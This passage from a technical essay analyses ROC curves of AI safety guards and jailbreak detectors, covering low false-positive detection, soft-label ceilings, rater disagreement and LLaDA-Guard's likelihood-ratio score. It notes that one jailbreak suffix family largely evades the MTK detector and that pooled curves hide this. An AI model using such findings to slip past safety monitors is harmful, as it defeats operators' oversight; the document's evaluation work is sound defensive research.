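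Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 makes ties worse. At a 1% FPR, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 15.5% using its stated confidence and 16.8% using its verdict probability. With reasoning off, it caught 10.0% using stated confidence and 30.6% using verdict probability. On several test sets, stated confidence caught nothing. The two scores usually ranked items similarly, with correlations above 0.8 on average, but stated confidence takes too few distinct values to set a strict threshold.

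Guards that don't reason can also be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the stronger guards in its tests, made relatively many errors at over 90% confidence. Overconfidence alone doesn't change the ROC curve, since stretching all the scores towards zero and one preserves their order. The curve gets worse when different items end up with the same score, or when harmless items that the guard confidently flags score higher than harmful ones.

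### Unequal spread

As noted earlier, two bell curves give a non-concave ROC curve whenever their spreads differ. To see why, put the benign scores at an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful scores at an average of m with a standard deviation of σ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score s is

log L(s) = s²/2 − (s − m)²/(2σ²) − log σ

If σ is 1, the squared terms cancel and a straight line remains, which rises with s. Otherwise the squared terms leave a parabola, which has to turn somewhere. Setting its slope to zero puts the turning point at

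s = m/(1 − σ²)

If harmful scores are less spread out than benign ones, σ is below 1 and the parabola has a peak. Beyond the peak, a higher score is weaker evidence of harm, which puts a hook in the bottom left of the ROC curve. If harmful scores are more spread out, the parabola has a lowest point instead. To the left of that point, a lower score is stronger evidence of harm, which puts the hook in the top right.

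By the formula in Gneiting and Vogel, the curve in this notation is

TPR = Φ((m + Φ⁻¹(FPR))/σ)

In the table, the harmful scores always average 2, but their spread shrinks. The last column shows the best performance any test on the same score can achieve. When the spread is small, the best test flags scores in a band around the peak of the harmful scores.

| Harmful spread σ | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, ordinary threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, best test |
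|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.921 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.949 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 26% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.972 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.975 | 5% | 38% |

As the harmful scores bunch together, the AUC rises and detection at 1% FPR falls sharply. Bunching lifts the lowest-scoring attacks above more benign items, which increases the AUC, but it also lowers the scores of the highest-scoring attacks, the only ones a strict threshold can catch. In the last row, the curve is below the diagonal for every FPR under 0.6%. The suffix family on Llama-2 shows the same pattern, less regularly.

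A wide spread of harmful scores has the opposite effect. With σ at 2, the AUC is only 0.814, but the TPR at a 1% FPR is 44%, higher than in any row of the table. The hook in the top right of the curve doesn't matter to an operator who can accept only a low FPR. Attacks from one template probably tend to have a narrow spread, and a broad mixture of harmful requests a wide one.

Radiologists' ratings give some reason to doubt that hooks are real. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating such ratings, cites Pan and Metz's observation that curves fitted with two bell curves show no hooks when the data are reliable. Its authors take this as strong evidence that the true curves have none. That may well be right for human readers, but the suffix-family results don't depend on a fitted curve, because the measured points themselves lie below the diagonal.

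Unequal spread can make the ROC curve non-concave even when scores don't follow bell curves. A long upper tail of benign scores is enough. Chegini and colleagues plotted the log-odds of QwQ-32B's verdicts and found that reasoning gave both classes heavier tails, so more safe items had very high scores.

### Alarming but innocent questions

Some of the benign items in that upper tail use the same words as harmful ones. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to look out for shoplifters may ask about common shoplifting methods just as a shoplifter would. Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on such questions. They set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 5% on ordinary benign prompts, then replaced those prompts with innocent ones that contain words associated with harm. These are five of the results.

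| Detector | TPR | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, alarming but innocent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

HSF, a small classifier on a model's last layer, flags these innocent but alarming questions almost as often as attacks. Its flag is therefore strong evidence that a prompt isn't ordinary, but very weak evidence that it is an attack rather than one of these questions.

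Whether this makes the whole curve non-concave depends on how common such questions are and how high they score. If they make up 2% of benign traffic, SelfDefend's overall FPR is about 5%, and these questions cause more than a fifth of its false alarms. If a guard gave alarming questions the highest scores and they made up 1% of benign traffic, its FPR would reach 1% before it caught any attacks.

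A real guard can give some of its highest scores to safe prompts. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts and scored each prompt by the probability of the first word of the verdict. In versions trained on balanced data, precision dropped slightly among the very highest scores, which suggests that a few safe prompts outranked most of the unsafe ones. The drop was slightly smaller when the training data included unsafe rewrites of safe prompts. Chu and colleagues also found that 18 of the 21 false alarms Qwen3Guard raised in its strict mode concerned politics. One prompt asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine.

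Sensitive words can produce a high risk score almost by themselves. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reworded a prompt into a plain inquiry but kept its sensitive words, and a model without special training still scored the risk above 0.88. After training, the guard scored innocent inquiries at 0.003 and attacks at 0.992, and its false alarms on 238 benign items fell from 85 to 1. Training can therefore remove much of this misordering, at least for the kind of traffic that the training data covers.

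Zhang and colleagues had less success when they added alarming but innocent prompts to the training data of other detectors. SelfDefend's FPR on these prompts fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection, but HSF's fell only from 32% to 27%, and its TPR dropped from 38% to 23%. MTK, whose FPR is 2%, has an advantage because a quarter of its benign reference prompts are of this kind.

Larger recent classifiers may now handle the easier cases. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested fast decision models as filters for prompt injection. None of the models with at least 4 billion parameters flagged any of 50 benign technical questions that contained security keywords, and a model with 0.8 billion flagged one. Zero false alarms in 50 is still consistent with a true rate of about 6%. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether some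 of these questions scored higher than real attacks.

### Why pooling attack families can hide a dip

Most published curves pool many families of attack. Every family is tested against the same benign prompts, so a given threshold produces the same FPR for all of them. At each FPR, the pooled curve's TPR and slope are therefore averages of the families' TPRs and slopes, weighted by how many attacks each family contributes. A family's curve is non-concave where its slope rises with FPR, but the pooled curve doesn't show this if the other families' slopes fall by enough at the same FPR.

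For example, MTK on Llama-3 catches an average of 17.4% of attacks across the twelve families at an FPR of 0.6%, and 74.2% at 3.2%. The averaged ROC curve has a slope of 29 from the origin to the first point and 22 from the first point to the second, so it shows no dip. But the average includes the suffix family, and MTK catches only 0.2% of those attacks at an FPR of 3.2%.

On Llama-2, we estimate that the suffix family's dip would show in the pooled curve only if that family made up more than about 19% of all attacks. This assumes that the other eleven families, which average a TPR of 61% at an FPR of 5.4% (a slope of about 11), gain another 5 points of TPR by an FPR of 7.6% (a slope of about 2). With equal weights for all twelve families, the pooled slope falls from 10.5 to 5.4, so the curve looks concave at that point. An attacker who knows that the suffix family works can send only suffix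 attacks, and then the suffix family's own curve applies.

If every attack family's curve is concave, the pooled curve is too, because an average of concave curves is concave. The same argument, with the axes swapped, applies to pooling groups of benign prompts. So a real dip in a pooled curve means that at least one attack family's curve dips against at least one group of benign prompts.

*Not proper ROC curves as new tool*, a paper on gene expression, looks for genes with S-shaped ROC curves because this shape may mean that one of the two classes contains two subgroups with different expression levels. A developer could look for hidden subgroups in a guard's data by reading the items that score just above and just below a dip. In MTK's case, nearly all the harmful items below the dip would carry the same kind of suffix.

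Estimating a separate curve for each attack family requires enough attacks in each one. The twelve families in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues range from 500 prompts down to 19. In the smallest, MTK detected 14 of the 19 attacks for Llama-2 at the 5% budget, a TPR of 73.7% with a 95% interval from about 49% to 91%. All the families also share the same 500 benign prompts, so one unusual cluster of benign prompts can cause a dip at the same FPR in several curves.

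## Can the ceiling be estimated for harmful content?

For many definitions of harm, the Neyman-Pearson ceiling is perfect detection. If a written policy determines from the text alone whether a message is harmful, the same text always gets the same label, so no text appears in both benign and harmful traffic. Every harmful text then has an infinite likelihood ratio, and the ceiling goes straight up the left edge of the ROC plot and along the top. This result is correct but not very useful, because the ceiling doesn't depend on how hard a message is to interpret. A request in a strong cipher counts as detectable even if no practical classifier could read it.

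The ceiling drops below perfect detection if innocent and malicious people send identical text, if some labels are wrong, or if the classifier receives only part of the information that determines the label.

Benign and harmful senders often ask dual-use questions in identical words. Most people who ask how to open a door without its key are locked out of their own homes, but a few are burglars. Suppose this question makes up 0.2% of benign messages and 5% of harmful ones, where "harmful" refers to the sender's intent, and everything else is perfectly separable. The best TPR is then 95% with no false positives, 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 100% at 0.2%. If questions like this made up 1% of benign messages and half of harmful ones, the best TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be only 55%. The ceiling therefore depends on how much of the harmful traffic has the same wording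 as benign messages. An operator could measure this by counting, but would need reliable information about the senders' intent, which isn't in the text.

Missing context has a similar effect. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts from each of three collections of toxic and ordinary posts. Their label for a text could change if they imagined that its author belonged to the group it mentions, instead of judging the words alone. A classifier that receives only the post can't determine which case applies.

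Ordinary labelled data can't determine the ceiling without further assumptions. If every text in a dataset is different and has one label, the data are consistent with perfect detection, because a classifier could memorise the labels. Inferring a lower ceiling requires an assumption about the distributions, for example that similar texts have similar probabilities of being harmful.

### The best AUC from soft labels

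Soft labels make that assumption unnecessary. A soft label is the probability that an item is harmful, for example the share of raters who call it so. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that soft labels are enough to calculate the highest AUC any classifier could reach, without looking at the items themselves. Let h and h′ be the soft labels of two random items, and q the share of all items that are harmful. Then

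AUC* = 1 − E[min(h(1 − h′), h′(1 − h))] / (2q(1 − q))

where E is the average over pairs of items. The chance that the first item is harmful and the other benign is h(1 − h′), and the chance of the reverse is h′(1 − h). The best ranking puts the item with the higher soft label on top, so it gets the pair wrong only in the less likely case. Dividing by 2q(1 − q), the chance that a random pair has one harmful and one benign item, gives the share of such pairs that even the best ranking gets wrong.

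The formula gives the right answer for the four message types. With equal numbers of harmful and benign messages, they have these soft labels:

| Type | Share of all messages | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.100 |
| B | 19% | 0.789 |
| C | 10.75% | 0.930 |
| D | 20.25% | 0.988 |

The minimum averages 0.03825 over all pairs, and 2q(1 − q) is 0.5. The best AUC is therefore 1 − 0.03825/0.5 = 0.9235, the same as the area under the ceiling. If every soft label were 0 or 1, the minimum would always be zero and the best AUC would be 1.

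Ushio and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate from n random items. If the soft labels are exact and q is known, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

√(log(2/δ) / (q(1 − q)n))

For 10,000 items, half of them harmful, the error is below 0.038 with 95% probability. This bound is too loose to distinguish a ceiling of 0.95 from one of 0.98. If only 1% of the items are harmful, the bound rises to 0.19. These bounds cover the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

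Real soft labels are rarely exact. Raters as a group may be overconfident or underconfident. Ushio and colleagues can correct any such distortion that preserves the items' correct order, provided each item also has a yes-or-no label that follows the true probabilities. They use isotonic regression, the same method that repairs misordered scores, to estimate the true probability for each distorted soft label. In one of their examples, the soft labels come from raters who saw shrunken images, and the yes-or-no labels come from people who saw the full-size originals. Shrinking the images made the raters less certain, and the yes-or-no labels make it possible to estimate by how much.

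The correction needs more data. The bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items. Random noise in the soft labels adds an error that more items can't remove. If each soft label is an average of several raters' votes, halving this part of the bound takes four times as many raters per item.

To test the method, Ushio and colleagues generated 10,000 points from two overlapping classes whose best possible AUC they could calculate exactly, then distorted the soft labels. The corrected estimates were close to the true value, while the uncorrected ones missed it by about ten times the width of their confidence intervals.

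They also ran experiments on six real datasets, which included images and pairs of sentences but no harmful content. Nobody knows the best AUC for real data, so they tested the estimators by replacing some labels with random ones, which lowers the best AUC in a predictable way. For example, replacing half the labels with random ones in the same proportions turns a best AUC of 1 into 0.75 and an AUC of 0.95 into 0.725. If a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 exists, the best AUC on the noisy data must therefore be between 0.725 and 0.75, and an estimate clearly outside that range is wrong. Developers could run this check on harmful-content labels too, although it tests only the estimator and not whether the labels reflect harm.

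### From soft labels to a whole curve

The formulas for error rates that Ushio and colleagues use in their proof also give the whole curve, including the far left. We sort the items from the highest soft label to the lowest and count an item with soft label h as h harmful items and 1 − h benign ones. If we flag the items at the top of the list, the rates are

TPR = (sum of h over flagged items) / (sum of h over all items)

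FPR = (sum of 1 − h over flagged items) / (sum of 1 − h over all items)

In the example, 405 of every 2,000 messages are of type D. They count as 400 harmful and 5 benign, which gives a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 0.5%, the first corner of the ceiling. Because of the sorting, no step is steeper than the one before it, so the estimated curve is always concave, even if the soft labels are badly wrong. Its shape is therefore no evidence that it is accurate.

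The far left of the curve is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on the very small probabilities that the most suspicious messages are benign. In a balanced sample of 10,000 messages, the ceiling's point at a TPR of 8% and an FPR of 0.1% comes from 405 type D messages, which count as 400 harmful and 5 benign. If their soft labels were one percentage point too high, the estimated FPR for the same messages would be about 0.02% instead of 0.1%.

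A few raters can't measure doubts this small. Suppose five raters judge every message, and each independently calls it harmful with a probability equal to its true soft label. All five will vote "harmful" on 94% of type D messages, but also on 70% of type C and 31% of type B. The estimated soft label, which is the share of "harmful" votes, is exactly 1 for all of these messages, as if no innocent message ever looked like them. The table shows how this changes the estimated curve, even with an unlimited number of messages.

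| Curve | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | 0.924 | 47% | 90% |
| Estimate from raw vote shares | 0.969 | 69% | 90% |
| Estimate after isotonic correction | 0.911 | 15% | 87% |

At an FPR of 10% all three curves nearly agree, but at 1% the estimates are far apart. Random voting noise raises the raw estimate because it makes messages look more clear-cut than they are. The corrected estimate is too low. With enough true labels, it becomes the ROC curve of the vote count, which can't separate a type B message from a type D message if both got five votes. Under these assumptions the ceiling always lies between the two estimates, and adding raters narrows the gap. But with five raters, an operator would learn only that the best TPR at a 1% FPR is between 15% and 69%.

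### Ambiguity or rater error?

The example also assumes that votes follow the true probability of harm. Real raters make mistakes, which can lower the estimated ceiling without making harm any harder to detect. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of harmful and benign items, with text that always shows which is which, but have 10% of its labels wrong at random. A classifier that is never wrong about harm would have an AUC of only 0.90 against these labels. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR would be 9%, because the harmful items that raters labelled benign would count as false alarms.

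Raters can also agree on a message that both harmless and malicious people send. All five would probably call the question about the locked door harmless, although some of the people asking are burglars. Its soft label would then be 0, and the estimate would leave out the kind of message that limits detection.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes of disagreement over safety labels into three groups:

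- operational failures, where raters misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's prompt when they should judge only the model's answer;
- policy ambiguity, where the rules don't settle a case, such as quoting offensive language for teaching;
- value pluralism, where people hold different views about what is harmful.

Better training and checking could remove disagreement of the first kind, and clearer rules could remove much of the second. Value pluralism would remain, but it limits only how well a classifier can predict a random person's verdict. A developer can choose one view, write it into the policy, and hold the classifier to it. All three kinds of disagreement differ from uncertainty about what the sender will do with an answer.

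The share of disagreement that is error probably varies between datasets. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when new annotators labelled the prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, 27.5% got a different yes-or-no label from the original. If both sets of labels had random, independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong about 16% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have understood "harmful" differently. The new annotators used a four-point scale, and when two of them disagreed, they were usually one step apart.

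*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives stronger evidence of rater error. Three people and three language models used detailed written definitions to judge intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed with one another on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. A review of the 91 cases where the human and model majorities differed on intent found two kinds of systematic human error. The models' greater agreement suggests that the definitions settle many more cases than the human votes imply, though it doesn't prove the models right, because they may share blind spots.

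With hate speech, by contrast, raters who disagree often seem to notice the same evidence but draw the line in different places. The raters of HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, marked the words that led to their decisions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hate speech and merely offensive language. When two raters chose different labels, they had marked substantially overlapping words 73% of the time. More careful reading wouldn't resolve such disagreements, though a more precise policy might.

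Some developers want their classifier to learn how raters disagree. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier trained on the percentage of raters who put a text in each category, and it treats safety as "a matter of social consensus rather than objective truth". These percentages are the right soft labels for that purpose. The ceiling estimated from them limits how well any classifier can predict a random rater's label, but not how well it can find messages that lead to harm.

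If there is a true answer, a classifier can be more accurate than the people who label its data. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to establish this without the true labels. With many raters whose correct answers tend to coincide, the average rater's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between raters. If two raters agree 81% of the time, the average rater is right at most 90% of the time. A model that matches the majority label on 93% of items is then right on at least 93% of them, and so beats the average rater. The 93% lower bound holds only if the model is right more often than wrong on the items where the majority is wrong. That assumption is doubtful for a guard trained on the same raters' labels, because it may well have learned their systematic mistakes.

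### Estimates for toxic and offensive language

Raters who judge the same item twice can help to separate opinion from error. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used about 100,000 such repeated judgments from Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that raters had labelled as toxic or not. If a rater gives a label that doesn't match their usual opinion with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability

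r = 2p(1 − p)

In one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of about 17.6%. The method corrects the votes for this noise, turning a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35. It then scores a classifier against each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority label.

| Classifier | AUC against majority labels | AUC against stable opinions |
|---|---|---|
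| Oracle that always gives the majority label | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Trained model | 0.973 | 0.726 |

The trained model is several years old, but the oracle's drop comes entirely from the labels. A newer model trained to reproduce the majority label would do no better.

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's performance as the highest any classifier could achieve. That is right for a classifier that outputs only yes or no, but a classifier that outputs a graded score could exceed the oracle's AUC of 0.734. The oracle's TPR is 49.4%, so about half of "toxic" opinions concern comments that most raters found acceptable. The oracle gives all of those comments the same score. A graded score could rank a comment that 40% of raters call toxic above one that no rater calls toxic, which would raise the AUC. The narrow gap between the trained model's 0.726 and the oracle's 0.734 therefore doesn't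 show that the model had almost no room to improve.

The adjusted score also depends on how the noise is estimated. The oracle's AUC was 0.806 when Gordon and colleagues estimated noise from patterns across raters instead of repeated judgments, and 0.697 with no noise correction. Repeated judgments reveal only random errors, so a rater who misreads the instructions the same way both times appears to have a stable opinion.

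Later work has found the same sensitivity. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied a dataset of offensive language with five raters per text. An off-the-shelf classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen rater 33.2% of the time. By the most cautious estimate, at least 13.7 percentage points of that error were unavoidable. Two other estimators gave 20 to 21 points.

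The results varied even more for emotion labels, where most texts had only about three raters. The estimated unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. When the task used a yes-or-no label for each emotion, the lowest possible error was 2.7% when estimated directly from the votes, but 3.7% and 11.2% with two estimators that allow for the small number of raters. Raw votes made the ceiling look too high, as in the five-rater example. These estimates are of overall error rates, and the TPR at a strict false-positive budget is even harder to estimate.

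### Upper bounds from divergences

A divergence, such as the total variation distance, is a single number that measures how different two distributions are. Mullhaupt and Peng show how to turn a whole family of divergences into upper bounds on the ceiling, with no need for soft labels. One bound uses the Hellinger affinity ρ, the sum of √(p₀(x) × p₁(x)) over all items. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. Every test must satisfy

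√(FPR × TPR) + √((1 − FPR) × (1 − TPR)) ≥ ρ

Another bound uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over harmful items. In the four-type example, ρ is 0.554 and the KL divergence is 2.45. The table compares the two bounds with the true ceiling.

| FPR | True ceiling | Hellinger bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 72% | 45% |
| 1% | 47% | 78% | 67% |
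| 10% | 90% | 93% | 100% |

Both bounds are correct, but at strict budgets they are far too loose to show an operator how much room is left. Mullhaupt and Peng also give a family of bounds that follows the whole curve. For any slope γ,

TPR ≤ γ × FPR + D(γ)

where D(γ) is the sum of p₁(x) − γ × p₀(x) over all items with a likelihood ratio above γ. Each γ gives a straight line that touches the ceiling, and together these lines trace it exactly. However, calculating D(γ) for every γ takes as much information as calculating the ceiling.

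Even a single divergence is hard to estimate from samples. Type D messages contribute 1.75 of the 2.45 in the KL divergence but make up only 0.5% of benign traffic. About 8% of random samples of 500 benign messages would contain no type D message, and the simplest estimate of the divergence would then be infinite. An underestimate is worse, because the supposed upper bound could fall below the true ceiling. The Hellinger affinity is less sensitive to rare types, but this also makes its bound very loose at low FPRs.

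### What the best known classifiers prove

Real classifiers can beat the ROC curve calculated from two equal-spread bell curves with the same AUC, so that curve isn't a ceiling. In the earlier comparison of four guards, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.998. Bell curves with that AUC would give a TPR of about 96% at an FPR of 1%, but WildGuard reached 99.6%. The bell-curve formula is still a useful reference for judging whether a classifier does unusually well or badly at low FPRs for its AUC.

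Existing classifiers give only a lower bound on the ceiling. It can't be lower than any classifier's ROC curve on the same evidence, or than the hull of all those curves. On the prompts in that comparison, the ceiling at a 1% budget is therefore between about 99.6% and 100%. The jailbreak tests on Llama-3 leave a much wider range, because the best internal detector there shows only that the ceiling at the same budget is at least about 42%.

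Any test that uses the same text gives a lower limit on the ceiling, including a panel of experts or a large language model that is too slow for production. If a slow model catches 90% of attacks and the deployed guard catches 60% at the same false-positive rate, the text contains evidence that the guard fails to use. The comparison should use fresh test data, and errors in the labels will still affect it.

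The lower limit can also be used to check soft-label estimates. If a classifier performs clearly better than an estimated ceiling, the estimate is wrong or the comparison is unfair, for example because test labels leaked into training. Inoshita treats such results as a warning of a problem rather than evidence of superhuman performance.

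## Does building a guard as a likelihood-ratio test reach the ceiling?

If no test can beat the likelihood ratio, developers could try to build a guard that computes the ratio directly. LLaDA-Guard, a guard model from September 2026, takes this approach. It is about as good as the best conventional guards, but some of them rank harmful messages better, so it probably hasn't reached the ceiling. The Neyman-Pearson lemma's guarantee applies only to the true ratio, and LLaDA-Guard thresholds an estimate of it.

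### Two ways to estimate the ratio

A generative classifier estimates how probable a text x is among harmful texts, p₁(x), and among benign texts, p₀(x), and scores x by the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x). A discriminative classifier estimates the probability that x is harmful directly, without modelling the text in either class. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so if their estimates are exact, both classifiers rank texts in the same order and reach the ceiling.

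Most guard models are discriminative. They read a conversation and predict a single verdict token (a word or part of a word), "safe" or "unsafe". Particle physicists also use discriminative classifiers, because their simulators can generate collisions but can't compute how probable a given collision is. In *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) prove that if a classifier's score is a strictly monotonic function of the likelihood ratio, one can recover the ratio exactly from the score's distributions. If the classifier ranks inputs in the wrong order, the same procedure still gives valid error rates, but the test detects less.

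Estimating the two distributions directly can take enormous amounts of data. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) explain in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with the number of measurements per item. If the error shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n examples with d measurements each, halving it takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for ten measurements. Picking the best rule from a fixed, limited family is much easier, since halving the error then takes only about four times as many examples, but that rule may itself be well below the ceiling.

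Real text is not the worst case, and in experiments neither generative nor discriminative classifiers always do better. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, including one on hate speech. Among the largest models, generative classifiers outperformed a standard discriminative one when labelled examples were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. Among the smallest models, only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data.

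### How LLaDA-Guard computes its score

*Safety Reconstructed*, which introduced LLaDA-Guard, defines its score as a difference of log-likelihoods:

score = log p(text | context, "unsafe") − log p(text | context, "safe")

By default, the guard flags a text if the score is above zero, which means the text is more probable under the label "unsafe". The context is only the label when the guard classifies a prompt, but it also includes the prompt when the guard classifies an answer.

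The log-likelihood ratio of a whole exchange is the prompt's log ratio plus the answer's log ratio given the prompt. LLaDA-Guard leaves out the prompt's log ratio when it judges answers. If harmful and harmless answers tend to follow different prompts, its score would therefore fall short of the best test on the full exchange, even with exact likelihoods. But leaving out that term also makes the guard less likely to flag a harmless answer because of its prompt. In a test with 250 safe answers, replacing a safe prompt with an unsafe one raised the share of flagged answers by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

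The likelihoods come from LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides. Such a model can't compute the likelihood of a text in one pass, as a model that predicts tokens from left to right can. LLaDA-Guard estimates it by hiding some tokens, measuring how much probability the model gives to the true ones, and scaling up:

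estimate = average over masks of (tokens in text / hidden tokens) × (sum of log-probabilities of the hidden tokens)

The default is three masks per label, each hiding 15% of the text. Two labels therefore require six passes through the model, whereas a verdict-token guard typically needs one.

The training loss has two parts. The moderation loss is the binary cross-entropy of the score against the correct label, which pushes the text's likelihood under the correct label up relative to its likelihood under the other label. The reconstruction loss falls as the text's likelihood under its correct label rises. Without it, the model could make both likelihoods unrealistically low as long as their difference was right.

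The moderation loss makes LLaDA-Guard partly discriminative, because it trains the score directly as the log-odds of harm. The developers fine-tuned LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter chat model on 40,000 examples from the safety datasets WildGuardMix (29%) and Aegis 2.0 (71%). Half the examples were unsafe, and half were prompts without answers. Training took under seven hours on one GPU.

### Results against verdict-token guards

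The developers compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guards on six sets of prompts and answers not used for training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR at the default threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all TPR levels. Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

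| Guard | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Calibration error | PHTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 92.66 | 0.0875 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 92.73 | 0.1091 | 77.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.23 | 90.58 | 0.1263 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 0.1384 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 87.34 | 0.0951 | 94.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.65 | 71.83 | 0.1605 | 98.0% |

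LLaDA-Guard has the best F1 and the lowest calibration error, though its lead over WildGuard in F1 is negligible. It comes fifth on AUPRC, behind WildGuard and all three sizes of Qwen3Guard, though the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, is barely ahead of it. AUPRC is the only one of these measures that depends purely on ranking.

F1 depends on where the default threshold is set. Qwen3Guard ranks items better than LLaDA-Guard but has a lower F1, so a different threshold would probably raise its F1. An operator who sets the threshold from a false-positive budget gets no benefit from a good default. The PHTest results also depend on the threshold. LLaDA-Guard flags 12% of the harmless prompts in that set and ShieldGemma only 2%, but ShieldGemma also misses most of the harmful content in several other test sets.

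The AUPRC results are evidence that LLaDA-Guard is below the ceiling. A test on the ceiling has the lowest possible FPR at every TPR, and therefore the highest possible precision, so no other guard given the same text could have a higher AUPRC. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B has an AUPRC of 89.79 and LLaDA-Guard has 84.52. Unless that gap is due to chance, or Qwen3Guard's training included the test labels, the prompts contain evidence of harm that LLaDA-Guard does not use.

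An ablation in the appendix of *Safety Reconstructed* tries to isolate the effect of the likelihood-ratio score. The developers took LLaDA-Guard's trained weights and had the model predict a verdict token instead. Over five test sets, the average AUPRC was 88.87 with verdict tokens and 91.62 with the likelihood-ratio score, and the average F1 was 79.23 and 83.29. (The appendix prints the last figure as 0.8599, but the main results give 0.8329, which matches the reported gain.)

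The likelihood-ratio score did better on every test set, but the comparison favours it because the developers had trained these weights to reconstruct text, not to predict verdicts. A fair test would train a second copy of LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to predict the verdict token. The comparison with other guards doesn't isolate the effect of the score either, because those guards have different underlying models and training data.

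### How the estimate differs from the true ratio

Three masks is far fewer than the 128 random masks Nie and colleagues needed for stable likelihoods with their better estimator, or the more than 1,000 they needed with the plain one. With three masks that each hide 15% of the tokens, any given token has a 61% chance of staying visible in all three, in which case the guard never scores it directly. If a single token in a 100-token prompt provided all the evidence of harm, with a log-likelihood ratio of 5, the estimated score would be 0 in 61% of runs and 11 or more in the rest.

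Real prompts usually spread their evidence over more tokens, and part of the noise cancels if the guard uses the same masks for both labels. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) proved this for a similar difference of likelihoods when the two estimates are positively correlated. On validation data, LLaDA-Guard's AUPRC stayed near 0.93 for masking rates up to 40%, and adding masks mainly improved calibration. The noise therefore seems to worsen the ranking only slightly on average, though these results don't show whether that holds for the highest scores.

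Choosing the masks more carefully could reduce the noise. *DACA-GRPO* (2026), a training method for diffusion language models, splits a text into groups of tokens and hides each group once. With seven groups, LLaDA-Guard would score every token, but it would need 14 passes instead of 6.

Even with unlimited masks, the estimate would not be the exact likelihood. Averaging over all masking rates from 0% to 100% gives a lower bound on a masked diffusion model's log-likelihood, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true log-likelihood ratio. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood negligible in a well-trained model, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also describes the bound as tight in practice.

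However, LLaDA-Guard's default masking rate is fixed at 15%, so it doesn't estimate this bound. At such a low rate, the model predicts each hidden token with most of the others visible, so evidence that tokens share can drop out of the estimate. For example, each message might be one word written twice, with a particular word used in 40% of harmful messages and 0.5% of benign ones. The true ratio for that word's message is 80. If the guard hides one word at a time, the model can copy it from the other with certainty under either label, so the estimated ratio is 1. Averaging over both possible numbers of hidden words gives exactly 80.

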